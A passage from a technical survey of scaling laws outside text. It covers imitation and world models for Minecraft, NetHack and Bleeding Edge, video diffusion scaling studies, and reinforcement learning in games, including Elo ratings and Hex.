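*Game-TARS* also suggests why loss can be a poor guide to play. More than 90 percent of actions in its recordings repeat the previous action, so a model can score well by continuing to press the same key. When the developers gave repeated actions less weight in the loss, overall accuracy at predicting actions fell from 59 to 47 percent, but accuracy at the moments when the player changed action rose from 12 to 39 percent. Success in combat tasks also rose, from 14.5 to 22.2 percent. OpenAI had a similar problem with VPT. Early versions often did nothing in 95 percent of frames, compared with 35 percent for human players, until the researchers removed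 frames with no action from the training data.

### Finishing the game by writing code

The agents that have progressed furthest in Minecraft since then are language models that do not play from the screen. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose Google coding agent the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, usually considered the end of the game. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs and had no training designed for Minecraft. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. This cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price.

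Defeating Minecraft's dragon required a far longer chain of steps than making a diamond pickaxe. The agents had to collect materials in a second, more dangerous region, find an underground portal and destroy ten crystals that kept healing the dragon. They divided the work and kept shared notes on what had gone wrong, and they won after the dragon had killed them 69 times.

This result is not directly comparable with VPT or Dreamer 4, because the agents received exact data from the programs on nearby blocks and creatures, even those behind solid rock, and standard software planned their routes. The language model had also learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data. Faldor and colleagues report a single run on Easy difficulty and did not test smaller or larger models, so there is no scaling curve. They also cite a community project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon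 on Normal difficulty, using 37 ready-made tools for actions in the game. General training on text and code can evidently replace a lot of gameplay data when the agent can act through programs, but Faldor and colleagues note that playing from pixels with a mouse and keyboard "remains much harder".

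## Imitation and world modelling in other games

A computer program that plays a game can supply almost any amount of play with exact action labels, which avoids the labelling problem in OpenAI's Minecraft data. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) used behaviour cloning to train networks to copy expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game from 1987.

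NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game and hides most of it from the player, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The NetHack agents learned to imitate AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules and averages about 10,000 points, compared with about 127,000 for human players. An existing dataset held 3 billion samples of the bot's play, and Tuyls and colleagues ran it until they had 150 billion. For each Atari game, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and then recorded about a billion samples of its play.

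### Loss and score in Atari and NetHack

The networks had 1,000 to 5 million parameters for Atari and 10,000 to 500 million for NetHack, with compute budgets from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOPs. In every game, the lowest loss at each budget followed a power law in compute. Tuyls and colleagues then had each network play 100 times in Atari and 1,000 times in NetHack. The best average score also mostly followed a power law. In seven of the eight Atari games, this score rose until it reached the expert's, where the law should break down because the network has nothing more to copy.

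In the first version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack* (2023), loss fell as C^−0.24 and score rose as C^0.55, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 42 percent and multiplies the score by about 3.5. There were no sudden jumps like those seen in Minecraft crafting.

The choice of games helps explain this. NetHack awards points throughout play, so a slightly better agent gets a slightly better score. Tuyls and colleagues deliberately picked games with fairly frequent rewards and left out Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare. They write that there is no general reason to expect game scores to scale smoothly.

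The best split of compute depended on the goal, as it did for image generators. In the first version, isoFLOP profiles gave an exponent for the best model size of 0.57 when the goal was low loss and 0.35 when it was a high score. When the goal is a high score, more of any extra compute should therefore go to training on more data. The 0.35 estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.52. Tuyls and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed and counted only the parts of the network that they scaled, and both choices can distort exponents fitted to small models.

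### Forecasting a stronger NetHack agent

In the first version of the paper, Tuyls and colleagues estimated the loss an agent would need to match AutoAscend's 10,000 points, then the compute needed to reach that loss. Isoflop profiles gave an estimate of 43 million parameters and 144 billion samples, while a parametric fit gave 17 million and 362 billion. Using earlier fits, they had trained an agent with 30 million parameters on 115 billion samples, which took about 20 times the largest compute budget in the fit. It scored 2,740 with a randomly chosen character and 5,218 with the easier monk character.

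That was a record for a neural network, but well short of the target. The run used a little over half of the compute assumed in the forecast, which should still have produced about 7,000 points according to the fitted exponents. The first version suggests two causes: poorly tuned training settings, and compute budgets too small to estimate the exponents accurately.

In the final version, Tuyls and colleagues replaced the LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, with a transformer. They also gave it the character's inventory as an input, because the expert had that information. The new agent's loss almost exactly matched the forecast, and its score was slightly higher than forecast. It scored 7,784 as a monk, 1.7 times the previous best for agents trained only on recordings, but the expert it copied averaged about 17,000. An agent trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning had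 already reached 10,588.

Longer extrapolations are much less certain. Tuyls and colleagues also fitted laws to NetHack agents trained by reinforcement learning and calculated the model size and steps of play needed to reach the human average. One fitting method gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps, and the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. Both require millions of times more compute than the largest run in the fit, and Tuyls and colleagues tested neither.

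### Human play in Bleeding Edge

A bot that follows fixed rules is easier to predict than a crowd of people, so Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft used human play from Bleeding Edge, a game in which two teams of four fight over areas of a map. Its developer, Ninja Theory, supplied about 530,000 recordings of screen images and controller actions, each roughly nine minutes long, for a total of 8.6 years of play. Some experiments used only the 1.1 years recorded on a single map.

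They trained transformers on two tasks, world modelling (predicting the next frame) and behaviour cloning (predicting the player's next action). They also fed in the images in two ways:

- As tokens. A separate, frozen network turned each frame into 256 or 540 codes from a list of 4,096. Another 16 tokens recorded the controller action.
- As one embedding. A small convolutional network, trained together with the transformer, turned each frame into a single list of numbers. VPT had a similar design.

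The 256-token version kept most of the important detail but lost some, such as enemies' health bars, so the 540-token version was added.

The table shows how the best model size grew with compute, estimated with two of Hoffmann's methods. The growth figures are calculated from the exponents.

| Task and image input | Exponent, frontier method | Growth for 1,000× compute | Exponent, parametric fit | Growth for 1,000× compute |
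|---|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling, 256 tokens | 0.49 | 30× | 0.52 | 36× |
| World modelling, 540 tokens | 0.62 | 72× | 0.78 | 219× |
| Imitation, 540 tokens | not possible | – | 0.32 | 9× |
| Imitation, one embedding | 0.66 | 95× | 0.47 | 26× |

World modelling with 256 tokens almost exactly matches what Hoffmann's group found for text, where model size and training data should grow equally as compute increases. The other rows differ widely, although the data come from the same game.

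The two methods also give different results for the same runs. For imitation with one embedding, the frontier method gives 0.66, which means most new compute should go into a larger model. The parametric fit gives 0.47, which means slightly more should go into data. Hoffmann's estimates for text differed by only 0.04 between these methods. Pearce and colleagues prefer the frontier method, but could not use it for imitation with tokens because the larger models were still improving when training ended.

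Their main comparison for imitation, 0.32 with tokens against 0.66 with one embedding, therefore mixes two methods. With the parametric fit for both, the exponents are 0.32 and 0.47, less than half as far apart. The 0.32 is also uncertain because it is based on four model sizes. The best model had 2 million parameters at 10^18 FLOPs and 11 million at 10^19. With an exponent of 0.32, the best size would have grown only to about 4 million.

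### Why the tokenizer changes the split

A tokenizer that uses more tokens per frame compresses the frame less, so each token carries less information and is easier to predict, partly because much of it can be inferred from neighbouring tokens. Pearce and colleagues reason that easier tokens require both a smaller model and fewer examples. They could not tell in advance which requirement would shrink more, so they measured it.

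In Hoffmann's formula, the exponent for the best model size, β/(α+β), rises if the data penalty falls faster relative to the model penalty. Plausibly, a model soon learns most of what it can from easy, repetitive tokens, so its size becomes the bottleneck.

The comparison between 256 and 540 tokens per frame is a confounded test of this idea. The 540-token frames were larger, at 300×180 pixels against 128×128, so each token covered more pixels despite the higher count. The tokenizers had different designs, and one set of models trained on a single map while the other trained on seven.

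A better-controlled experiment used RT-1, a dataset of 14 days of people operating a robot arm to do things like pick a banana out of a bowl. Pearce and colleagues kept the frames at 128×128 pixels, trained tokenizers that produced 16, 36, 64, 100 or 256 tokens per frame, and trained world models of five sizes with each tokenizer, three times each. Power laws also appeared in this robot data. The exponent rose with the number of tokens per frame, but the largest model had only about a million parameters, so the direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size.

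The same thing happened with text. The best model size grew as C^0.66 when the models read books one character at a time, and as C^0.44 when they used GPT-2's tokenizer, which packs several characters into most tokens. That gap is larger than the one Aghajanyan's group found between molecules and ordinary text, even though the books were the same. Henighan's group saw no such effect, but their exponent for 64×64 images was also higher with more codes per image. The exponent for the best split therefore depends on both the data and the tokenizer, so it makes little sense to give one for "images" or "games" alone.

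### Why imitation needs so much data

Imitation with tokens used the same transformer design and recordings as world modelling with 540 tokens, but its best models were much smaller. At 10^19 FLOPs, the best world model had 110 million parameters, ten times as many as the best imitation model.

One cause is that the imitation model learns from few of the tokens. Each time step takes 556 tokens, of which 540 describe the image and 16 the action. The world model learns to predict the image tokens, which are 97 percent of the total, and the imitation model learns to predict the action tokens, which are 3 percent. Actions are also less specific targets than image tokens. An image token may stand for one colour and texture on one part of the map, but a player pushes the stick forward to chase an enemy, to escape from one or to get somewhere.

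Pearce and colleagues imitated both conditions with small models of Shakespeare's text. When the loss counted every character, the exponent for the best model size was 0.63. It fell to 0.15 when they counted only the last of every 16 characters and replaced the possible answers with two arbitrary groups.

A transformer with a million parameters performs about a billion operations per action if it must first read 556 tokens, but only about 2 million if it reads each image as one embedding. Compared with a small model that reads embeddings, one that reads tokens does more computation before each decision, so it can keep learning from new data for much longer before its size limits it.

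### A world model at ten times the compute

To test the 256-token law, Pearce and colleagues trained a world model with 894 million parameters, using about ten times more compute than any run in the fit. Its loss stayed slightly above the forecast, which they attribute to limited tuning. They found that the model size and number of tokens agreed well with the predicted optimum at the point where the training curve came nearest to the forecast, about 1.58×10^21 FLOPs.

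This is a real extrapolation, but a weaker test than it seems. The researchers chose the point because it was close to the forecast, and once compute and model size are fixed, C = 6ND determines the number of tokens, so one agreement follows from the other. The model had also made about three passes over the data by then. *RoboJEPA* (2026) has since compared scaling laws for robot world models against held-out models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

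The same arithmetic gives about 330 tokens per parameter for the large run. World models of this kind can therefore have the same exponent as language models but, like image generators, need over ten times as many tokens for a given model size.

### Loss as a stand-in for performance

All of these laws describe loss, and Pearce and colleagues did not test the trained agents in Bleeding Edge. They argue that loss is more practical to measure because it is available at every step of training, while testing an agent in a modern game takes many repeated runs and often some fine-tuning first. They also argue that earlier studies reported a weak link between loss and how well agents played because the models overfitted small datasets. Overfitting is not an issue when nearly all the training data is new to the model.

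They read loss and score values from the graphs in Tuyls and colleagues' study and found a correlation between the two stronger than −0.94 in every game. For their own world models, they generated 1,024 ten-second videos from each of several checkpoints and compared them with the real recordings. Loss had a correlation of 0.77 with one measure of video error and 0.83 with another.

These correlations suggest that large improvements in loss usually come with better results. But almost any two measures that improve with scale will be strongly correlated across several orders of magnitude of compute. A developer choosing between two models with similar losses therefore can't use a correlation over the whole range to tell whether the one with the slightly lower loss will play better.

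The Atari and NetHack agents also copied a single strong expert, so predicting its actions more accurately meant playing better. Human recordings include weak players, and a good model learns to predict their mistakes too. VPT, which learned from human play, showed that prediction loss and playing skill can diverge widely.

An agent needs more from a world model than realistic video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained world models that infer actions from ordinary video and used them to plan robot movements. More data, larger models and longer training generally improved the predictions. Longer training also improved planning, but larger models mainly helped one of the two designs tested, and more data had no significant effect on planning. The paper suggests that its planning tasks may be too simple to reveal the improvement.

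### Behaviour cloning across more than 40 games

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, an open study, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and how well the models played, and paid particular attention to whether larger models act for the right reasons. They collected over 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in more than 40 games, mostly 3D, including DOOM, Fortnite and Minecraft. *NitroGen* (2026) trained on a larger collection, 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games, but extracted the actions automatically from public videos, while Yue's team recorded the actual keys and mouse movements.

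The models had 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. For the scaling experiments, Yue and colleagues used about 7,000 hours, or 500 million frames, and trained each model on 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 percent of it. They repeated the data until the model overfitted or stopped improving, then took its lowest test loss. For the largest model, the result was

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

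where D is the number of different training frames. L is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. Ten times more data removes about 42 percent of the reducible part. The curve fits closely at all four model sizes, but each fit has three constants and five points over a 17-fold range of data, and Yue and colleagues did not use it to forecast a larger run. Because they fitted each model size separately, the law also gives no best split of compute.

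Performance in the games improved less clearly. The table shows results from two simple test games that the team built, with 16 runs per model. It also shows the average number of mistakes, such as walking into walls or missing targets, that human raters counted in 18 videos of DOOM and Quake. The raters did not know which model they were watching.

| Parameters | Seconds per hovercraft lap | Hits made minus hits taken, shooting game | Mistakes per 100 seconds |
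|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 4.2 |

Increasing the parameter count eightfold made hovercraft laps about 10 percent faster and more consistent, but barely changed the shooting score. The drop in mistakes is more convincing, though there were only a few short videos.

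Loss was also a misleading measure of early models, which had good training results but played badly because the training videos had been compressed and the live game image had not. Two resizing functions also contributed to the gap, even though their results looked identical to a person. Varying the colours, sharpness and position of the training images reduced it.

### Do larger models rely on the right causes?

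A model that copies behaviour can learn the wrong reason for an action. In a standard example, a driving model sees that the brake light is usually on when the driver brakes, and learns to brake because the light is on. It predicts well on recordings, but on the road it fails to start braking when an obstacle appears. Similarly, a model trained on games can predict well by repeating the last action and ignoring the screen, a problem *Game-TARS* also encountered.

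Yue and colleagues first built a toy version of the braking problem. The network's inputs were whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. They measured how much more likely the network was to brake when there was an obstacle but no light than when there was a light but no obstacle. Networks with more layers learned the correct rule faster. A network without non-linear layers made no progress, even though it could represent the rule.

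There was no such clear right answer for the full-size models, so Yue and colleagues measured how much these models relied on the screen. They replaced about half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the actions unchanged, and calculated how much the model's predictions shifted. The shift grew with model size and the amount of data, except when there were only 30 million frames.

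This is good evidence that larger models with enough data rely less on their own past actions, but weaker evidence of causal reasoning, because a model that reacted to irrelevant scenery would also score highly. The score kept rising even after models began to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. Yue and colleagues recommend reading it together with the test loss.

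## Video generation

A video generator has to produce dozens of mutually consistent frames. Most are diffusion models trained on the same loss as image generators. They refine all the frames of a clip together, usually guided by a caption or a first frame.

A video clip takes far more tokens to represent than an image. In *Chimera*, Adobe's study of image and video generators, a 256×256 picture is 256 tokens, while a five-second clip at 448×288 is about 10,600, even though the autoencoder merges every four frames into one. Ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with every other, therefore makes about 1,700 times as many comparisons for the clip as for the picture.

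Much of a clip changes little from one frame to the next, but a video model has to follow moving objects, remember what has gone out of view and keep the camera's motion consistent. Some models generate a clip in chunks, so a mistake in an early chunk becomes part of the input for later ones. Models that generate all frames at once avoid this, but their quality still falls when a clip is longer than the ones they trained on. Adobe researchers trained a model on five-second clips and used it to generate 30-second ones. Its FID over the last five seconds was 6.5 percent worse than for a five-second clip. For two other open models, Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, FID was over 50 percent worse. The test used a picture size and frame rate that those two models were not designed for, which may have hurt their scores.

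### Small models and careful tuning

*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to four models with 17 million to 260 million parameters, trained on 17-frame clips. The team found that video models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate and to the batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update to its parameters. Larger models needed lower learning rates and larger batches, so the team fitted formulas for the best settings before comparing model sizes.

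With the tuned settings, isoFLOP profiles gave an exponent of 0.41 for the best model size, and a parametric fit gave 0.43. With one fixed learning rate and batch size for every model, the two methods gave 0.52 and 0.36. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 18 times larger according to the tuned isoFLOP fit and 37 times larger according to the untuned one.

Yin and colleagues also tested their loss law on larger runs. A model with 720 million parameters, trained with about 100 times the largest budget in the isoFLOP fits, had a loss within 0.15 percent of the forecast. That is accurate for such a long extrapolation, although the error is larger as a share of the reducible loss. Like the large run by Liang's group, this run doesn't test the split of compute.

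Besides the models' small size, another reason for caution is that Yin and colleagues started from the weights of PixArt, an existing image generator. The count of training tokens therefore leaves out the pictures the models had already learned from. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* that this may bias the measured scaling.

### Images and video in one family of models

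*Chimera* avoids both problems. Adobe's researchers trained 29 model sizes from scratch, and no run went through its data more than once. The models are mixtures of experts, with about 55 million to 4 billion parameters active for each token. Three quarters of their layers use a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

The researchers tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to larger ones using rules called HeteroP. Earlier rules, such as μP, which Chickering's group used for ABRA, scale settings by the width of the whole network. HeteroP calculates a separate ratio for each kind of component, because some components grow with the network and others stay fixed. Across a 56-fold range of model sizes, the best base learning rate stayed close to 0.001. Without HeteroP, it shifted with model size, and some runs became unstable.

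They then estimated the best model size with all three of Hoffmann's methods, for 256×256 images and for low-resolution video. The growth figures in the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Method | Exponent, images | Growth for 1,000× compute | Exponent, video | Growth for 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier of training curves | 0.505 | 33× | 0.564 | 49× |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.481 | 28× | 0.555 | 46× |
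| Parametric fit | 0.516 | 35× | 0.544 | 43× |

The image results agree closely with ABRA's 0.495 and with Hoffmann's result for text. For video, somewhat more of any new compute should go into a larger model. All three methods support this, but they use the same training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments. When the researchers repeatedly refitted the parametric formula to random subsets of the models, 80 percent of the video exponents fell between 0.47 and 0.80, a range that includes the value for equal growth of model and data.

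The fitted formulas themselves are

L_image = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

L_video = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of visual tokens. The exponent for model size is nearly the same in both, but the data penalty falls faster for video, so model size becomes the bottleneck sooner. In practice the difference is small over the measured range. By these formulas, the best model at 10^18 FLOPs has about 40 million active parameters for images and 34 million for video. At 10^21 FLOPs, both have between 1.4 and 1.5 billion.

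*Chimera* tentatively suggests that a video model must represent motion, the camera and the correspondence between frames as well as everything an image model represents, which could make a larger network more valuable relative to more data. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring frames resemble each other, so each token carries less information. Pearce's group found that the exponent for model size rises when this happens. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

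Yin's results show the opposite shift. Their video exponents of 0.41 to 0.43 favour data over model size. They also fitted the same kind of model to single frames. With the approximation C = 6ND, their fitted penalties imply an exponent of 0.59 for images and 0.48 for video, so adding frames moved the best split towards data. *Chimera* is the better guide because it is better controlled, with many more model sizes and video budgets that reach over 100 times those in Yin's isoFLOP fits. Still, the two studies found opposite shifts, so they do not settle whether video needs larger models than images do.

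Developers usually train video models on images and video together, so they also have to choose the ratio between them. Adobe's researchers tried between one and five images per video clip. The best ratio for image loss fell from about 4:1 at 10^18 FLOPs to 3:1 at 10^19. Video loss was always lowest at 1:1, the highest share of video they tried, so the true optimum may contain more video. Choosing the wrong model size did far more harm than choosing the wrong ratio.

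Network design also had a large effect. At about 2 billion active parameters, the complete *Chimera* system needed about a seventh as much compute as a Wan2.1-style transformer to reach the same loss.

### How far a fixed collection of driving video goes

Video for training self-driving cars is expensive to collect, and privacy law restricts it. Besnier and colleagues at the French company Valeo had 5,500 hours of footage, which they cut into about 6.3 million training clips of 2.5 seconds each. In more than 200 runs, they trained models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters from scratch, then fitted separate power laws for model size, number of clips processed and compute.

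The exponent was about 0.74 for clips processed and 0.21 for model size. Besnier and colleagues conclude that longer training is the fastest way to improve a model of fixed size. But the larger exponent applies only to the small gap between a model's current loss and its floor, and larger models have lower floors. By their formulas, doubling the training of the 1.1-billion-parameter model from 10 to 20 million clips lowers its loss by about 0.002. Doubling its size instead lowers the loss by about 0.003, for a similar increase in compute. They too find that larger models are the better choice at larger compute budgets.

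Besnier and colleagues then forecast the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times larger than any in the fit. The forecast was 0.0753 and the actual loss was 0.0781, an error of 3.6 percent. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so the improvement was only about 60 percent of what they expected. They had to lower the larger model's learning rate during training to keep it stable, which they think explains the shortfall.

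One experiment tested when data would run short by training a 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million clips drawn from smaller and smaller pools of footage. Cutting the pool from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though each clip was repeated about 200 times. With 5.5 hours and about 2,000 repetitions, the loss rose sharply.

Language models tolerate far less repetition, since repeated text loses half its value within about ten passes. Besnier and colleagues suggest that diffusion training helps because each pass adds different noise to a clip, so the model never sees exactly the same input twice. The 4 percent increase still matters, since it is about 70 percent of what the next larger model, with slightly over twice the parameters, gained at equal training. Larger models would probably also memorise a small pool of clips sooner.

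Picture quality mostly improved as the loss fell. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is a counterpart of FID that compares features of whole clips, here extracted by two different video networks. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

| Parameters | Loss after about 10 million clips | FID | FVD, I3D features | FVD, VideoMAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.115 | 26.9 | 176 | 198 |
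| 135 million | 0.097 | 10.7 | 68 | 117 |
| 447 million | 0.089 | 8.7 | 48 | 99 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.083 | 5.6 | 34 | 89 |
| 9 billion | 0.078 | 4.9 | 37 | 76 |

The two versions of FVD give conflicting results for the last step. In one difficult five-second example, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's scene broke down after about 2.5 seconds, while the largest model kept the street and the car's turn consistent throughout.

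### Better loss, wrong cube

Video frames can be consistent and realistic but still show the wrong event. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a computer can check what happened in the video. The model receives a picture of a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine turns, and generates a video of the turns. The camera shows three faces, so 12 of the 24 stickers are hidden at any time. To colour a sticker correctly when it comes back into view, the model has to work out where the turns have moved it.

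Guo and colleagues trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 8 million videos, using each video once. Validation loss approximately followed a power law, but when models differed in size, the one with the lower loss was not always more accurate. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model. Yet it coloured all the visible stickers correctly in 3.67 percent of the frames checked after each turn, compared with 41 percent for the smaller model.

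The loss averages over the whole picture, so a few stickers of the wrong colour probably add little to it. Guo and colleagues also measured the loss with the true earlier frames as input, whereas in the accuracy test the model continued from its own frames and carried its mistakes forward. They used the same optimiser settings for every model size, which may have held back the largest model, but poor tuning alone cannot explain why a model with lower loss produced worse cubes.

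With more training, the order reversed. The largest model reached 83.7 percent accuracy after 3.14 petaflop-days, while a model with 120 million parameters improved only from 48.1 to 49.3 percent between 5 and 8 million videos. Scale helped, but the loss was a poor predictor of when it would. Power laws fitted to the error rate were not much better, since their estimates of the compute needed for 98 percent accuracy differed widely depending on which results were included in the fit.

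The puzzle is easy for a network that predicts the sticker colours as symbols instead of drawing them. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of such a transformer, with only 2.8 million parameters, and after 20 turns they predicted all the visible stickers correctly in 94 and 99.9 percent of cases. Training the smallest video model to predict these symbols too, and to use its predictions while generating video, raised its accuracy from 31.1 to 67.3 percent with the same number of videos. A model with 550 million parameters needed about 30 times the compute to match that accuracy without this training.

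### More examples of the same tasks

A broader test produced similar results for data scaling. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) covers 150 kinds of puzzle, such as collecting a key in a maze and taking it to the door of the same colour. The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.2, an open video generator, on up to 500,000 examples and scored its videos with fixed rules. Half of the test tasks were of kinds that appeared in training, and half were of new kinds.

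| Training examples | Score on familiar kinds of task | Score on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Humans | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The improvement on new tasks shows that the model learned something that transfers, but both scores stopped rising at about 200,000 examples, well below human level. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* attributes the plateau to basic limits of current video generators. The experiment cannot show this, because it used one model size and trained only a small set of added weights. A model of fixed capacity is likely to level off, as Baidu's small speech recognisers did. The extra examples were also new instances of the same kinds of puzzle, so they added little variety.

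Kang and colleagues had earlier asked whether video generators learn physical laws well enough to handle cases outside their training range. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* cites their work as evidence that scaling alone does not close the gap between a video generator and a model of the world. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *YoCausal* that Kang and colleagues' dataset has 3 million synthetic two-dimensional videos from only 70 kinds of scene. Such simple scenes let researchers control exactly what is new to the model, but they provide less evidence about natural video.

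### Larger models and videos played backwards

Xie and colleagues used real footage instead, and found some evidence that scale helps. They measured the loss of 13 open video generators on 1,232 videos of everyday events, physics demonstrations, people and animals, each played forwards and backwards. A model that has learned how events unfold should have a higher loss on the reversed version. Comparing two losses from the same model avoids the problem that Guo's group found with comparing losses across models.

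A reversed video can look odd even when it doesn't reverse cause and effect, as when a car drives backwards along a road. Xie and colleagues therefore also calculated a causal gap, which is how much more often a model preferred the forward version for videos that showed one event causing another, such as a hammer breaking a vase, than for videos that didn't.

Across the 13 models, a ranking that combined both measures had a correlation of 0.66 with parameter count. This shows only a scaling trend, though Xie and colleagues read it as a sign that scaling laws extend to causal understanding. The larger models also came from different developers and differed in their data, design and release date. Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of these differences.

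| Model family | Parameters | Forward version preferred | Causal gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 1.3 → 14 billion | 45.5% → 53.2% | 5.4 → 5.9 |
| CogVideoX | 2 → 5 billion | 41.5% → 49.9% | 0.9 → 5.1 |
| LTX-Video | 2 → 13 billion | 58.9% → 56.5% | −0.2 → −4.3 |
| Humans | – | 79.1% | 8.7 |

Chance is 50 percent, so even the larger Wan2.1 model barely detected reversal. Its causal gap was half a point above the smaller model's, a difference too small to mean much with 1,232 videos. CogVideoX improved more clearly. The larger LTX-Video model did worse than the smaller one on both measures, but it was also a later version, so the two differed in more than size.

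## Reinforcement learning in games

Nearly all the models described so far trained on data that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that taught VPT to craft a diamond pickaxe, the agent generates its training data by playing, so the data change whenever the agent does. A weak agent rarely reaches the later parts of a game, so it has little chance to learn about them. The network's target also changes during training, because the value of a position depends on how well the agent will play from there.

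Reward is also awkward to measure. The imitation agents in NetHack had a cross-entropy loss, but reinforcement learning usually has none, and the average score may not rise smoothly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but raising that average to 15 or 20 takes little extra skill. The score can therefore stall while the agent improves, then jump.

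### When larger networks get worse

For years, larger networks did not reliably help in reinforcement learning. According to *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, a forum post from early 2023, the largest networks trained mainly by reinforcement learning before then were the StarCraft and Dota 2 agents, with 139 and 158 million parameters. GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many.

The changing data are part of the reason. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the problem without reinforcement learning, by training image classifiers and occasionally shuffling the labels so that the networks had to keep relearning the task. Shallow and deep networks both learned well when the labels stayed fixed, but after each shuffle the shallow networks partly recovered while the deep ones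 collapsed. The gradients, which are the signals used to adjust each layer, had faded as they passed through the deep networks. Deep networks playing Atari games collapsed in the same way. Adding shortcuts between layers prevented the collapse, and wider networks then performed better. Using a different optimiser without the shortcuts had a similar effect. With both changes, the agent beat the original in 90 percent of 57 Atari games.

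Two DeepMind projects had found strong scaling trends by 2023. According to the forum post, DreamerV3, a forerunner of Dreamer 4, learned faster and reached higher scores as it grew from 8 to 200 million parameters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that an agent called AdA improved with larger networks, longer memory and more varied training tasks. However, when AdA trained only in a flat, simple room, larger versions got worse, and the version with 265 million parameters in its main network learned almost nothing unless it began by imitating a smaller agent.

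### Elo ratings

In games between two players, researchers can avoid the problem of uneven rewards by recording only who wins. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating R such that

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score is the share of games A wins, with a draw counting as half. Equal players score 50 percent each. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

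The Elo formula can also be written in terms of each player's strength, γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. A's expected score against B is then γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). If a player's rating rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, C, its strength grows as C^(s/400). A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength follows a power law in compute.

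Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so researchers have to choose the zero point. The rating system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails, the ratings can't predict who will win.

### Small boards forecast larger ones

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using up to 10^17 FLOPs, and saved 2,800 versions from different points in training. These versions played about 700 million matches. Jones set the Elo scale so that perfect play has a rating of zero.

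The training method was DeepMind's AlphaZero. A network suggests moves, and a search program looks ahead to improve on them. The network then trains on games that this stronger combination plays against itself.

On every board, as compute increased, the best achievable rating stayed at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and finally levelled off at perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes about 118,000 times the compute.

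Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and forecast the curves for the larger ones. The forecasts were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as the fit included more small boards. Most scaling studies extrapolate to a larger model on the same task, so a forecast for a harder task is unusual and valuable. This test was somewhat easier than a blind forecast, because Jones tried several formulas before choosing this one.

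More training compute could also make up for less compute when choosing moves. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search could not be reduced further.

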